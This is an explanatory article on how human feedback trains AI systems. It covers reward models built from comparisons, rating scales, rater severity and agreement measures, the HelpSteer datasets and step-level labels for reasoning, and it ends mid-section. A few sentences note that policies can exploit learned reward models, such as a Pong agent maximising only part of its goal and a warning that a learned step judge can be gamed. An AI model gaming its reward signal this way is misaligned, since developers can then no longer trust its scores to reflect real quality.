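# Graded human feedback: rating scales, reward models and how strict to be as training proceeds

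## How human judgements train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare or score what the system produces, a second network learns to predict their judgements, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that its outputs get higher predicted scores. Developers use the method for goals that are easier to recognise than to write down, such as a helpful answer to a question or a clean backflip by a simulated robot.

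Most of the human judgements used to train a chatbot enter late in the process, during post-training. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) divides the making of a language model into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and post-training, which turns the resulting document generator into a conversational assistant.

Anyone who collects such judgements must decide how fine the grades should be, how to convert them into numbers that a training algorithm can use, and how many to collect at each stage. They must also decide whether an answer that earned top marks in the first week should still earn them in the tenth. These decisions all affect the model through the same training loop.

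### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that the loop could work with large neural networks. Their systems played Atari games and moved simulated robots, but a language model can go through the same four steps.

1. **The policy produces outputs.** The policy is the system in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible action or answer a probability. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. For a chatbot the situation is the user's prompt and the action can be the whole answer. The same prompt can yield two different answers, which gives people something to compare.
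2. **Raters judge the outputs.** A rater is a person who judges outputs for use in training. Christiano and colleagues showed raters, mostly contractors, pairs of video clips one to two seconds long. The rater picked the better clip, called the two equal, or declined to compare them. The average judgement took three to five seconds.
3. **A reward model learns from the judgements.** The reward model is a network that learns from human judgements to give any output a numerical score. To build one for text, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains.
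4. **Reinforcement learning changes the policy.** The policy produces more outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes a gradient update: a small change to the network's internal numbers in the direction that raises the expected score.

Then the loop starts again with the changed policy.

To see what a gradient update does, suppose a policy has only two answers, A and B, each with a probability of 0.5, and the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 0. The average score is 1. In the simplest such policy, one adjustable number sets the odds of A against B, and the gradient on that number is the product of the two probabilities and the gap in scores: 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. A modest step in that direction raises the probability of A to 0.55 and the average score to 1.1. If the probability of A had started at 0.01, the gradient would have been 0.01 × 0.99 × 2, or about 0.02.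 Good answers that a policy almost never produces therefore hardly affect its training, which is one reason people consider rewarding mediocre answers on the way to good ones.

A reward model is needed because reinforcement learning on these tasks can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people could watch. Christiano and colleagues' raters judged less than 1% of the policy's behaviour and the reward model scored the rest, which cut the need for human judgements by roughly a factor of a thousand. With 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, they trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. On a set of simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the tasks' true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the policy learned a good deal on most of them, but in Qbert it never got past the first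 level, perhaps because very short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

### Why the outputs have to be current

On-policy data are outputs drawn from the current policy, and they matter because the policy changes during training. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes a version of the loop in which the first clips come from a policy that acts at random. A rater who compares these clips is choosing between random movements. By the middle of training the robot may be walking, and a reward model fitted only to those early comparisons has no direct evidence about which walk is better.

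Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, and the policy performed poorly. In Pong it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to volleys that repeated the same sequence endlessly. The reward model had captured part of the goal (keep the ball in play) and the policy had maximised that part. The comparisons in this test came from the game's true score, not from humans, so accurate judgements of the wrong outputs were enough to cause the failure without any rater error.

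### From comparisons to scores

A rater's choice between two outputs is not yet a score for either. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength $p$ and assumes that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

If each strength is the exponential of a score, $p_i = e^{r_i}$, then dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

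$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two outputs with equal scores give a probability of 0.50. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The Elo system in chess works on the same principle, using the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other.

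Training the reward model means finding scores that make the raters' actual choices probable. Write $y_c$ for the output the rater chose, $y_r$ for the one the rater rejected, and $x$ for the prompt. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big).$$

The table shows this for several score differences. The last column gives the size of the gradient, $1 - \sigma$, which is how strongly one comparison pushes up the score of the rater's preferred answer relative to the other.

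| Score of chosen output minus score of rejected output | Predicted probability of the rater's choice | Loss | Push on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

So a comparison that contradicts the current scores moves them a lot, and one that agrees with a wide existing gap barely registers.

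The model's probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. As Lambert points out, adding 10 to every score changes none of the probabilities, so a score of 2.3 means nothing by itself. If raters split evenly over two excellent answers, and evenly again over two dreadful ones, those comparisons don't show which pair was the excellent one. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled their rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread before passing them to the training algorithm.

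A plain choice also doesn't show how strongly the rater prefers one response. That margin has to come from proportions. If 73 raters in 100 prefer A to B, the best-fitting difference between their scores is about 1; if 95 do, it is about 3. But when a pair has only one judgement, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so something else has to limit the scores. Lambert reports that developers most often make only one pass through the comparison data, to avoid overfitting. Christiano and colleagues penalised large network weights and assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, the predicted probability can never exceed 0.95, and the loss from a mistaken click can never exceed about 3.

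Training can easily include ties. Christiano and colleagues counted a verdict of "equal" as half a vote for each side, which pulls the two scores together. They threw out pairs that the rater could not compare.

### Three meanings of "graded"

People use "graded feedback" for at least three different things, and a training set-up can have any one of them without the others. Suppose a rater reads summaries of a drug trial, and a good summary reports three findings.

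*Judgements of degree* record how good an output is or how much better it is than another. A rater might give a summary 4 out of 5, which is a pointwise rating, or call it much better than another summary, which is a graded comparison. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an early example, let raters enter any value from 0 to 1. Earlier raters could only prefer one side, stored as 0 or 1, or call the two equal, stored as 0.5. A loss of the kind above can use a value such as 0.8 directly, just as it uses 0.5 for a tie, though there are other losses for graded comparisons.

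*Partial credit* is a score above zero for an output that meets only part of what the task asked. The summary with two findings out of three gets 0.67 instead of 0. Yu and colleagues note that in tasks with a definite goal, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise is so sparse that learning is inefficient, and that one remedy is to reward the policy for getting closer.

Raters can give partial credit without being told to, and without a rating scale. In the driving game Enduro, a policy that acts at random rarely passes another car, so training on the game's own points is slow. Christiano and colleagues had raters pick the better of two clips. They found that the raters tended to favour any progress towards passing, and that the policy trained on these choices outscored one that a standard algorithm had trained on the points.

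Under *a standard that changes over time*, the summary with two findings earns full marks in the first week, when most summaries report none, and half marks in the tenth. Animal trainers do something similar when they shape behaviour, rewarding rough approximations first and closer ones later. The rater could apply a changing standard using a five-point scale or a simple pass or fail.

### Two schedules

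"Feedback schedule" is also ambiguous. It can mean a query schedule, the plan for how many judgements to collect at each stage of training, or a strictness schedule, the plan for how good an output must be to earn a given score at each stage.

Christiano and colleagues reduced the rate of queries during training, a schedule they called "label annealing". They collected a batch of comparisons on the untrained policy, then roughly halved the number of queries per step each time the number of steps doubled. They wanted a decent reward model from the beginning and enough later judgements to keep it accurate as the policy reached new situations. Real contractors worked at uneven rates, so their queries followed the schedule only roughly.

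None of this made the standard stricter. The contractors worked from a one- or two-sentence description of the task, which they received before they started. A plain comparison also has no pass mark to raise. As the policy improves, the rater sees better clips but is still asked which of the two is better.

Strictness matters once raters give pointwise scores or decide what counts as a pass, and raising it can then conflict with the way reward models learn. Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward model to all the comparisons collected so far. If a reward model is fitted the same way to scores given under a rising standard, its data may contain the same summary twice, with a 5 from week one and a 3 from week ten. A model that minimises squared error will predict 4, which is wrong for both weeks. Comparisons avoid this problem as long as raters keep the same view of which of two outputs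 is better.

### Human ratings in 2026

Human raters are no longer the only source of judgements. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model compares the outputs. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program checks the output, for instance by running code against tests. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs, which can come from humans or a language model.

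AI raters are popular largely because they are cheap. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, estimates that one piece of human preference data costs $1 to $10 or more, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent, even from GPT-4o, which is now an old model. He also repeats a rule of thumb that human data have high noise and low bias, while AI data have low noise and high bias. Collecting more data averages out noise but doesn't remove bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines this bias as any difference between the AI rater's preference probabilities and people's. With the numbers used above, if 73% of people prefer A but the AI rater picks A 95% of the time, a million AI labels will give a very precise estimate of 3 for the score difference, when it should be 1.

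Developers can sometimes use automatic checks instead of human raters. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) observes that developers who do so no longer have to correct for raters' biases but must instead certify that the checking program is correct and covers enough cases. No such program exists for many things people want from a chatbot, such as tact.

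Recent sources agree on the trend in human rating but give few figures for how much remains. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) says human feedback is still central to post-training, alongside synthetic data that developers generate from written specifications of model behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, says many systems keep some human supervision to anchor quality. Lambert reports that leading laboratories treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Outsiders can check little of this. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* holds that most providers depend heavily on RLHF but finds little transparency about the process. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists preference data from reinforcement learning among the training text, which would fit human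 and AI judgements equally well.

Human judgements can also be used earlier in the pipeline, to train a model that writes scoring criteria. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model that writes rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for scoring a research report. People compare pairs of reports, and the model earns reward when its rubric ranks the report they preferred above the one they rejected. The reward also includes an AI judge's score for the rubric's quality, but only the human comparisons directly reflect what people thought of the reports.

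## Designing the rating scale and checking that raters agree

Before collecting judgements, a developer has to decide whether raters see one answer or two, whether they make a plain choice or a graded one, whether they can declare a tie, and whether they answer one question or several. These choices determine how much a single judgement can convey and affect whether two raters mean the same thing when they click the same button.

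### Rating one answer or comparing two

In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert calls the choice between ratings and relative judgements the biggest decision in collecting preference data. Developers commonly train on relative judgements and keep ratings as extra information.

A rating can carry more information than a comparison. A plain comparison has two possible results, so it carries at most one bit, while a five-point rating can carry up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. A rater who gives nearly everything a 4 conveys far less. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) train simulated robots on ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". They add that a rating can mark an output as poor in itself, which a comparison can't.

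Rating may also be less tiring than comparing, at least for robot videos. Kharyal and colleagues cite a 2024 study by White and colleagues in which people reported less mental effort when rating than when comparing. Participants in Kharyal and colleagues' own study reported a low workload when rating two robotic tasks, though they differed a lot. This may not carry over to text. Rating one clip instead of comparing two halves the watching, but someone rating a single long answer still has to decide what each score means.

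For text, the best evidence comes from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA dataset in which raters scored both answers to a prompt and then compared them. The gap in helpfulness scores mostly matched the stated preference, with a correlation of 0.90. But when two answers had the same helpfulness score, the raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the five-point scale was too coarse to record differences they could see. Wang and colleagues also tried converting score gaps into preferences, but early experiments with reward models trained on the result were disappointing.

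### Strict and lenient raters

A score reflects both the quality of an answer and the habits of the person scoring it. Severity is a rater's steady tendency to score lower than other raters. Suppose answer A is worth 3 and answer B is worth 4. If A goes to a lenient rater who adds a point to everything, and B goes to a strict rater who takes a point off everything, A gets a 4 and B gets a 3. The worse answer has the higher score even though neither rater was careless.

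To see when this happens, write $q_A$ and $q_B$ for the true worth of the answers and $s_r$ for the severity of rater $r$, so that the rater gives answer A the score $q_A - s_r$. If rater 1 scores A and rater 2 scores B, the gap between the scores is

$$(q_A - s_1) - (q_B - s_2) = (q_A - q_B) - (s_1 - s_2).$$

With severities of −1 and 1 this comes to −1 + 2 = 1, in favour of the wrong answer. If rater $r$ judges both answers, the gap is

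$$(q_A - s_r) - (q_B - s_r) = q_A - q_B = -1,$$

and the severity has gone. The same thing happens if one rater gives two separate scores and the developer subtracts them, so the benefit comes from having the same person judge both answers, whatever the format.

The cancellation only works for a constant. Four other habits survive it in whole or in part:

- **The scale runs out.** If the lenient rater scores A and B on a five-point scale, where a third answer C is worth 5, then B and C both get a 5. The difference between them has disappeared and subtraction can't bring it back.
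- **The rater avoids the ends.** Someone who never gives a 1 or a 5 squeezes all the gaps together. The order usually survives but the size of the gaps doesn't, and answers at the extremes end up tied with merely good or bad ones.
- **The rater drifts.** Severity can change over weeks or within an afternoon. Kharyal and colleagues relate this to research on "response shift", in which people adjust their internal standards over time. If a rater scores A in week one and B in week ten, the two severities differ and don't cancel. Seeing both answers at the same moment solves this.
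- **The rater favours a position.** In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or people may favour what they read last. A bias of that sort adds a constant to every comparison, so developers need to randomise the order.

Drift makes scores especially hard to interpret during training because the model is changing too. If scores stay level for ten weeks, the answers may have stopped improving, or they may have improved while the raters became stricter. A developer can find out by slipping some week-one answers into the week-ten batch and checking whether they get the same scores. Drift is accidental, unlike a decision to raise the standard.

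### Recording how much better

Comparisons can also be graded. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of asking people which of two robot movements they preferred. One let them choose A, B or about equal. The other was a slider from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, with ten steps on each side of the middle.

Their robot scored each movement as a weighted sum of features, such as its speed and the height of its path, and had to work out the weights a person had in mind. A plain choice of A over B rules out every set of weights under which B would score higher. A slider position between the middle and the end also gives the size of the gap between the two scores, so without noise, only the sets of weights that produce exactly that gap remain.

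In simulations of a driving task with ten features, the slider helped with every method of choosing questions. With the slider, the match between learned and true weights (1 is perfect) after 20 questions was 0.86 instead of 0.77 for the best method, and 0.75 instead of 0.64 for random questions. But the simulated people answered according to the same model that the learning algorithm assumed.

Wilde and colleagues then ran two studies, with 18 and 14 people, in which a robot learned how each person wanted a drink served. Each person gave ten answers with each method. Reward functions learned from the slider predicted people's later answers significantly better than those learned from the three options, but in the main test those later answers were also slider positions, which may have favoured the slider. When people watched the movements the robot had learned, they rated the two methods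 about the same. The three options scored slightly higher in one comparison and the slider in the other, but neither difference was significant. People also found the slider slightly harder to use and no more expressive.

Kharyal and colleagues summarise this work as showing that graded comparisons outperform plain ones. Graded comparisons did predict preferences better, but the studies with people didn't show that they led to better final behaviour by the robot, which is what the user cares about. These were small robotics studies that predate the current generation of AI systems, so they are weak evidence either way about raters who read long answers.

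The slider also brings back a difference between raters. In Wilde and colleagues' model, each person pushes the slider all the way once the gap reaches a certain size, and that size varies from person to person. Suppose two people with the same preference and the same severity rate a gap that is 30% of the largest possible one. The person who saves the end of the slider for the largest gap will set it to 0.3, and the person who reaches the end at half that gap will set it to 0.6.

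### How many levels, and whether to allow ties

Developers have used different scales, with little published evidence for any of them. Lambert describes a five-point comparison scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from early work at Anthropic with no tie. The developers using the eight-point scale, as in other projects, reduced the answers to a win or loss before training the reward model, so training didn't use the finer distinctions that raters had spent effort making.

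More levels help only if raters can tell them apart and use them in the same way. Written definitions make this more likely. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reserves "slightly better" for minor differences or matters of taste, and calls for "much better" when one answer is correct and the other isn't. Without such definitions, a third level of preference may mostly reflect which raters tend to choose strong words.

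Wang and colleagues left a tie option out of HelpSteer2-Preference so that raters would have to choose a side and look harder at small differences. Even so, 22% of the cleaned data ended up as ties because raters chose opposite sides and their scores averaged to zero.

A forced choice also needs a rule for when raters can't see a difference. The guidelines told raters to prefer the shorter answer. This is a reasonable tie-breaker, but some "slightly better" labels then record the developer's rule about length rather than the rater's judgment. A tie button avoids this, and Wilde and colleagues think their "about equal" option is one reason people found the three-way choice easier than the slider.

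HelpSteer2-Preference also let raters decline to choose, with a button for "neither response is valid". The button sets a minimum standard, which a comparison otherwise lacks. In one example from the guidelines, a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One response says 8 pm and the other says 10 pm, but the right answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time. Training a reward model to prefer the closer of the two wrong answers would do little good.

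### One overall score or several

A rater can give one score for overall quality or a separate score for each attribute. In HelpSteer2, raters score five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Separate scores help explain a low overall mark and make raters consider points they might otherwise skip.

Training a reward model on all five HelpSteer2 attributes didn't produce a better model than training on helpfulness alone, at least on one benchmark. Wang and colleagues trained both versions and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. The helpfulness model scored 93.0 and the five-attribute model 92.4. The gap is small, and the five-attribute model did better on the hardest chat questions, by 85.5 to 84.2.

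Using several attributes also means deciding how to combine them. A 5 for correctness is good, but a 5 for verbosity only means that the answer is long. Wang and colleagues searched for weights, including negative ones, that did well on RewardBench. A single score avoids the need to choose weights, but each rater then weighs the attributes privately, and two raters may weigh them differently.

### How NVIDIA collected the HelpSteer data

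Most developers disclose little, so NVIDIA's three datasets are unusually useful. For the original *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 people in the United States rated responses using written criteria for every rating level, and at least two human reviewers checked each annotation. But only one person scored each response, so there was no way to measure agreement between raters. For *HelpSteer2*, three to five people scored each response.

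For HelpSteer2-Preference the steps were as follows.

1. The data company Scale AI gave each prompt, with two responses, to three to five raters who worked independently.
2. Each rater scored both responses from 1 to 5 on the five attributes.
3. The rater chose one of seven options. Three favoured the first response (−3 for much better, −2 for better, −1 for slightly better), three favoured the second (1, 2 and 3), and the last was "neither response is valid".
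4. The rater wrote a justification. The guidelines ranked what should count: following the instructions came first, then correctness, formatting and clarity.
5. NVIDIA's researchers discarded the "neither" answers, kept the three remaining answers that were closest together, and averaged and rounded them.
6. They dropped the task if those three answers spanned more than two points, which removed 10% of tasks. They also left out tasks with an average of zero.

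This left 7,118 pairs. The table shows how the rules apply to four sets of answers. The first two are Wang and colleagues' examples, and the other two are made up.

| Raters' answers | Closest three | Spread | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 4 | Dropped for disagreement |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2 | Average rounds to 0, not used for training |
| −3, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 1 | Second response "better" (2) |
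| −3, −3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 0 | Second response "much better" (3) |

The filter is meant for cases like the third row, where one rater probably misread something. In the last row, two of the five raters strongly prefer the first response, but the final label doesn't reflect their preference.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) kept the seven options and the filter but changed who rated the responses and how. The dataset has 40,476 samples, more than four times as many as its predecessor, from over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Science questions went to people with relevant degrees, coding questions to people with software engineering experience, and questions in other languages to fluent speakers. Raters could search the internet but couldn't use a language model.

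The new guidelines also tied the strength of a preference to the gap in helpfulness scores: at most one point for "slightly better", one or two for "better", and at least two for "much better". This gives "much better" a more definite meaning, but the comparison adds less information beyond the two scores.

Detailed ratings take a lot of work. For each pair of responses, a HelpSteer3 rater gives ten attribute scores, writes 50 to 250 words on how helpful each response is, states a preference and explains it in 10 to 50 words. By contrast, Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed a few seconds to compare two robot clips.

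Even with detailed guidelines, raters used the scale differently across HelpSteer3-Preference. Labels in the general, science and coding parts cluster around "better" on either side, while those in the multilingual part cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations. Scale AI, which handled the first three parts, may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements than raters at Translated, which handled the multilingual part. Or the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection called ShareGPT, may have been easier, so the responses differed less.

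Neither explanation fits all the data. Scale AI's raters also produced HelpSteer2-Preference, where labels cluster around zero. The coding prompts also came from ShareGPT, but their labels don't cluster around zero. The change in guidelines may also have contributed. A developer who pools such data can't easily tell whether one vendor's "better" means the same as another's "slightly better". To find out, the developer would need to have both vendors rate the same few hundred pairs.

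### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. It can mislead because raters who guess will sometimes agree too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Suppose two raters choose between A and B, each picks A half of the time, and they agree on 70% of pairs. They would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4, which means their agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect. If they instead mark answers as pass or fail and each passes 80%, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and 70% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.06.

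On a graded scale, plain kappa has the defect that any mismatch counts as a complete failure, so a 4 against a 5 is as bad as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa counts disagreements by size. In the quadratic version, which NVIDIA's researchers use, each disagreement counts as the square of the distance:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference observed}}{\text{average squared difference expected by chance}}.$$

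If a lenient rater scores four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a strict rater scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, they rank the answers identically but never give the same score. Plain kappa is −0.23, which is worse than chance. Weighted kappa is 0.71, because the squared difference between their scores is always 1 and would average 3.5 by chance.

On a comparison scale, weighting treats a −1 against a 1 the same as a 1 against a 3, because both pairs are two points apart. But in the first case the raters disagree about which response is better, and in the second they disagree only about how much better it is, so agreement on the winner is worth reporting separately.

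For HelpSteer2-Preference, weighted kappa was 0.489 on the raw answers. It rose to 0.843 after keeping the three closest answers to each comparison and dropping comparisons where those three still differed widely, and to 0.878 after removing the zeros. Wang and colleagues take the rise as a sign of reliable data, but the filter guarantees part of it. If three answers span at most two points, the average squared difference between them can't exceed 2.67. If the surviving answers were spread evenly over the six options, the average expected by chance would be 9.33, so kappa would be at least 0.71 even if the raters had been guessing. The real answers bunch nearer the middle, which makes this minimum lower but still well above zero. So 0.489 is the better guide to how far the raters agreed, because the higher figures describe only the data left after cleaning.

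HelpSteer3-Preference has a kappa of 0.890 after filtering, with 0.896 for the general part and 0.857 for the multilingual part. Raters disagreed by about the same amount in both parts. Working back from the published spread of the labels gives an average squared disagreement of roughly 0.87 for the general part and 0.83 for the multilingual part. The multilingual kappa is lower because those labels cover a narrower range, which reduces the disagreement expected by chance.

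Raters may also agree more when they compare two responses directly than when their separate scores are subtracted. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a weighted kappa of 0.389 for differences between unfiltered HelpSteer2 helpfulness scores, compared with 0.489 for the direct comparisons. The two scales have different numbers of steps and only the subtraction allows ties, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

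### Estimating severity

Kappa shows that raters differ but not which ones are strict. Researchers in educational testing have long handled this with Rasch models, which estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers from the same results. A many-facet Rasch model adds other influences on the score, such as how strict the rater is.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits a model of this type to five-point scores for summaries:

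$$\log \frac{P(\text{score} = c+1)}{P(\text{score} = c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of summary $i$, $\rho_r$ is the severity of rater $r$, $\delta_d$ is how hard it is to score well on dimension $d$ (such as coherence), and $\tau_c$ is how hard it is to get from score $c$ to the next one up. Suppose $\theta_i = 1$, $\delta_d = 0$ and $\tau_3 = 0.5$. For a lenient rater with $\rho_r = -0.5$, the right-hand side is 1, so between a 3 and a 4, the rater gives the 4 with probability 0.73. For a strict rater with $\rho_r = 0.5$, the right-hand side is 0, so the two scores are equally likely. If one rater scores two summaries on the same dimension, subtracting one equation from the other removes $\rho_r$, as in the simpler algebra above.

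The model can separate severity from quality only if raters overlap. If rater 1 scores only summary A, and no one else scores it, adding 1 to both $\theta_A$ and $\rho_1$ changes no probability, so low scores could come from a strict rater or a bad summary. Giving each item to several raters, in varying combinations, puts the estimates on a common scale.

This version of the model also assumes that all raters share the same thresholds and that each keeps a constant severity. If a rater avoids 1s and 5s, that person's scores will therefore fit the model badly rather than appear strict or lenient. To check whether a rater's severity has drifted, an analyst can treat that person's scores from week one and week ten as coming from two different raters and compare their severities.

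Language models that act as raters need the same checks. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) fitted many-facet Rasch models to the ratings that nine language models gave to comments in a hate speech dataset. The language models differed systematically from human raters in severity and in how they used the scale, and ordinary evaluation would largely have hidden these differences. Work on correcting human labels in the same way is also recent. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, cites a 2026 paper by Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish on removing rater effects from the human labels used in AI evaluation.

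### Mistakes and real disagreement

After scores are corrected for severity, raters may still prefer different answers. Some of these disagreements are mistakes, such as misreading the question or clicking the wrong button, and a developer can reduce them with better training, more raters and a filter. Others are real differences in preference between raters who read everything carefully. Adding raters won't remove those differences, but it will give a better estimate of how opinion is split.

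Zhang and colleagues studied rater disagreement in HelpSteer2 and another dataset, MultiPref. After setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, they found that raters disagreed about the winner in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs. They then read samples and sorted the causes into ten categories, allowing more than one per pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
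|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and got responses of 356 and 53 words. A rater could prefer either without being mistaken. Other cases involve values more directly, such as when one response lists acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet and the other rejects the idea.

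The row for errors covers cases in which a response contained a mistake. Some raters may have missed it while others saw it and thought it minor, so the row doesn't measure carelessness. Sorting the disagreements also required judgement. When three of the researchers classified 50 more pairs from each dataset, their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58. But the broad finding that differences in taste and interpretation account for most disagreements doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

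The HelpSteer filter uses only the scores, so it can't tell whether a lone −3 among 1s and 2s is a slip or comes from the only rater who noticed a false claim. One check is to show raters some of the same pairs again a few weeks later. Raters who contradict themselves were probably careless or undecided, while those who give the same minority answer twice probably mean it. Written justifications also help, since "I prefer the shorter one" and "the date is wrong" should be handled differently.

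None of this is possible if a developer keeps only the averaged label. Zhang and colleagues could do their study because the creators of both datasets still had the individual answers, which they had not released before.

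## Grading parts of an answer and giving partial credit

A single score for a whole answer doesn't show which parts were good or bad. If a ten-line solution gets 2 out of 5 because of a slip in line seven, the low score also applies to the six correct lines before it. Raters can avoid this by labeling each step of an argument, marking the phrases that contain errors, or checking the answer against a rubric. Each method produces several judgments per answer, and the developer then needs a rule for combining them.

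### Labels on reasoning steps

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, asked people to check solutions to competition mathematics problems. A model based on GPT-4 had written the solutions, with one step on each line. Raters gave each step one of three labels:

- **Neutral:** the step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify.
- **Positive:** the step is all of these and also makes progress.
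- **Negative:** anything else, including a step that is too hard to check.

After the line 5x = 6x − 14, for example, "so x = 14" is positive, "now I need to find x" is neutral and "so x = −14" is negative. The neutral label lets developers decide later whether to count such steps as good or bad.

Raters stopped at the first negative step. This shortened the work and spared them from deciding whether a step that follows correctly from a mistake counts as correct. The dataset has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

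Lightman and colleagues used these labels to train a process reward model, which predicts the label of each step. They scored each whole solution by multiplying the predicted probabilities that its steps were correct. They had the GPT-4 model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and selected the highest-scoring solution to each. The selected solution had the right final answer for 78.2% of the problems.

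The process reward model, which is trained on step labels, also did better than an outcome reward model, which is trained only on whether the final answer is right. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the process reward model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for a majority vote. However, the two reward models were trained on different solutions. A smaller experiment used identical solutions for both, with the large process reward model replacing the human raters, and step labels still gave better results at every amount of data.

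These results are now old, and they concern choosing among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues didn't use the reward model to train the system that wrote the solutions, so that system had no chance to learn how to exploit the reward model. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) warns that a learned judge of steps can be gamed, just like a learned judge of whole answers.

A verifier's score on a test can depend on how the test defines an error. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and marks the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench, a test of error-finding, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. As training went on, the LeanPRM verifier more often flagged a step before the one ProcessBench marks, doing so 158 times at one checkpoint and 379 times at a later one.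 *LeanPRM* suggests that the different definitions explain most of the verifier's shortfall on ProcessBench, but doesn't test this.

Stopping at the first error also doesn't suit every task. *BioPRM* (2026) covers laboratory protocols, where an early error doesn't necessarily make the later steps wrong. A wrong temperature in step two may not affect whether step six names the right reagent, so the labels can mark several separate errors.

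### Labels on sentences and phrases

Raters can mark errors even in text that isn't a chain of deductions, as most text isn't. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had raters highlight three kinds of error in answers to factual questions. The raters seldom agreed on where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence or part of a sentence contained one, so the researchers used these larger units for the rewards.

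| Kind of error | Unit that receives a reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Part of a sentence | 0.3 |
| False or unverifiable | Sentence | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 0.3 |

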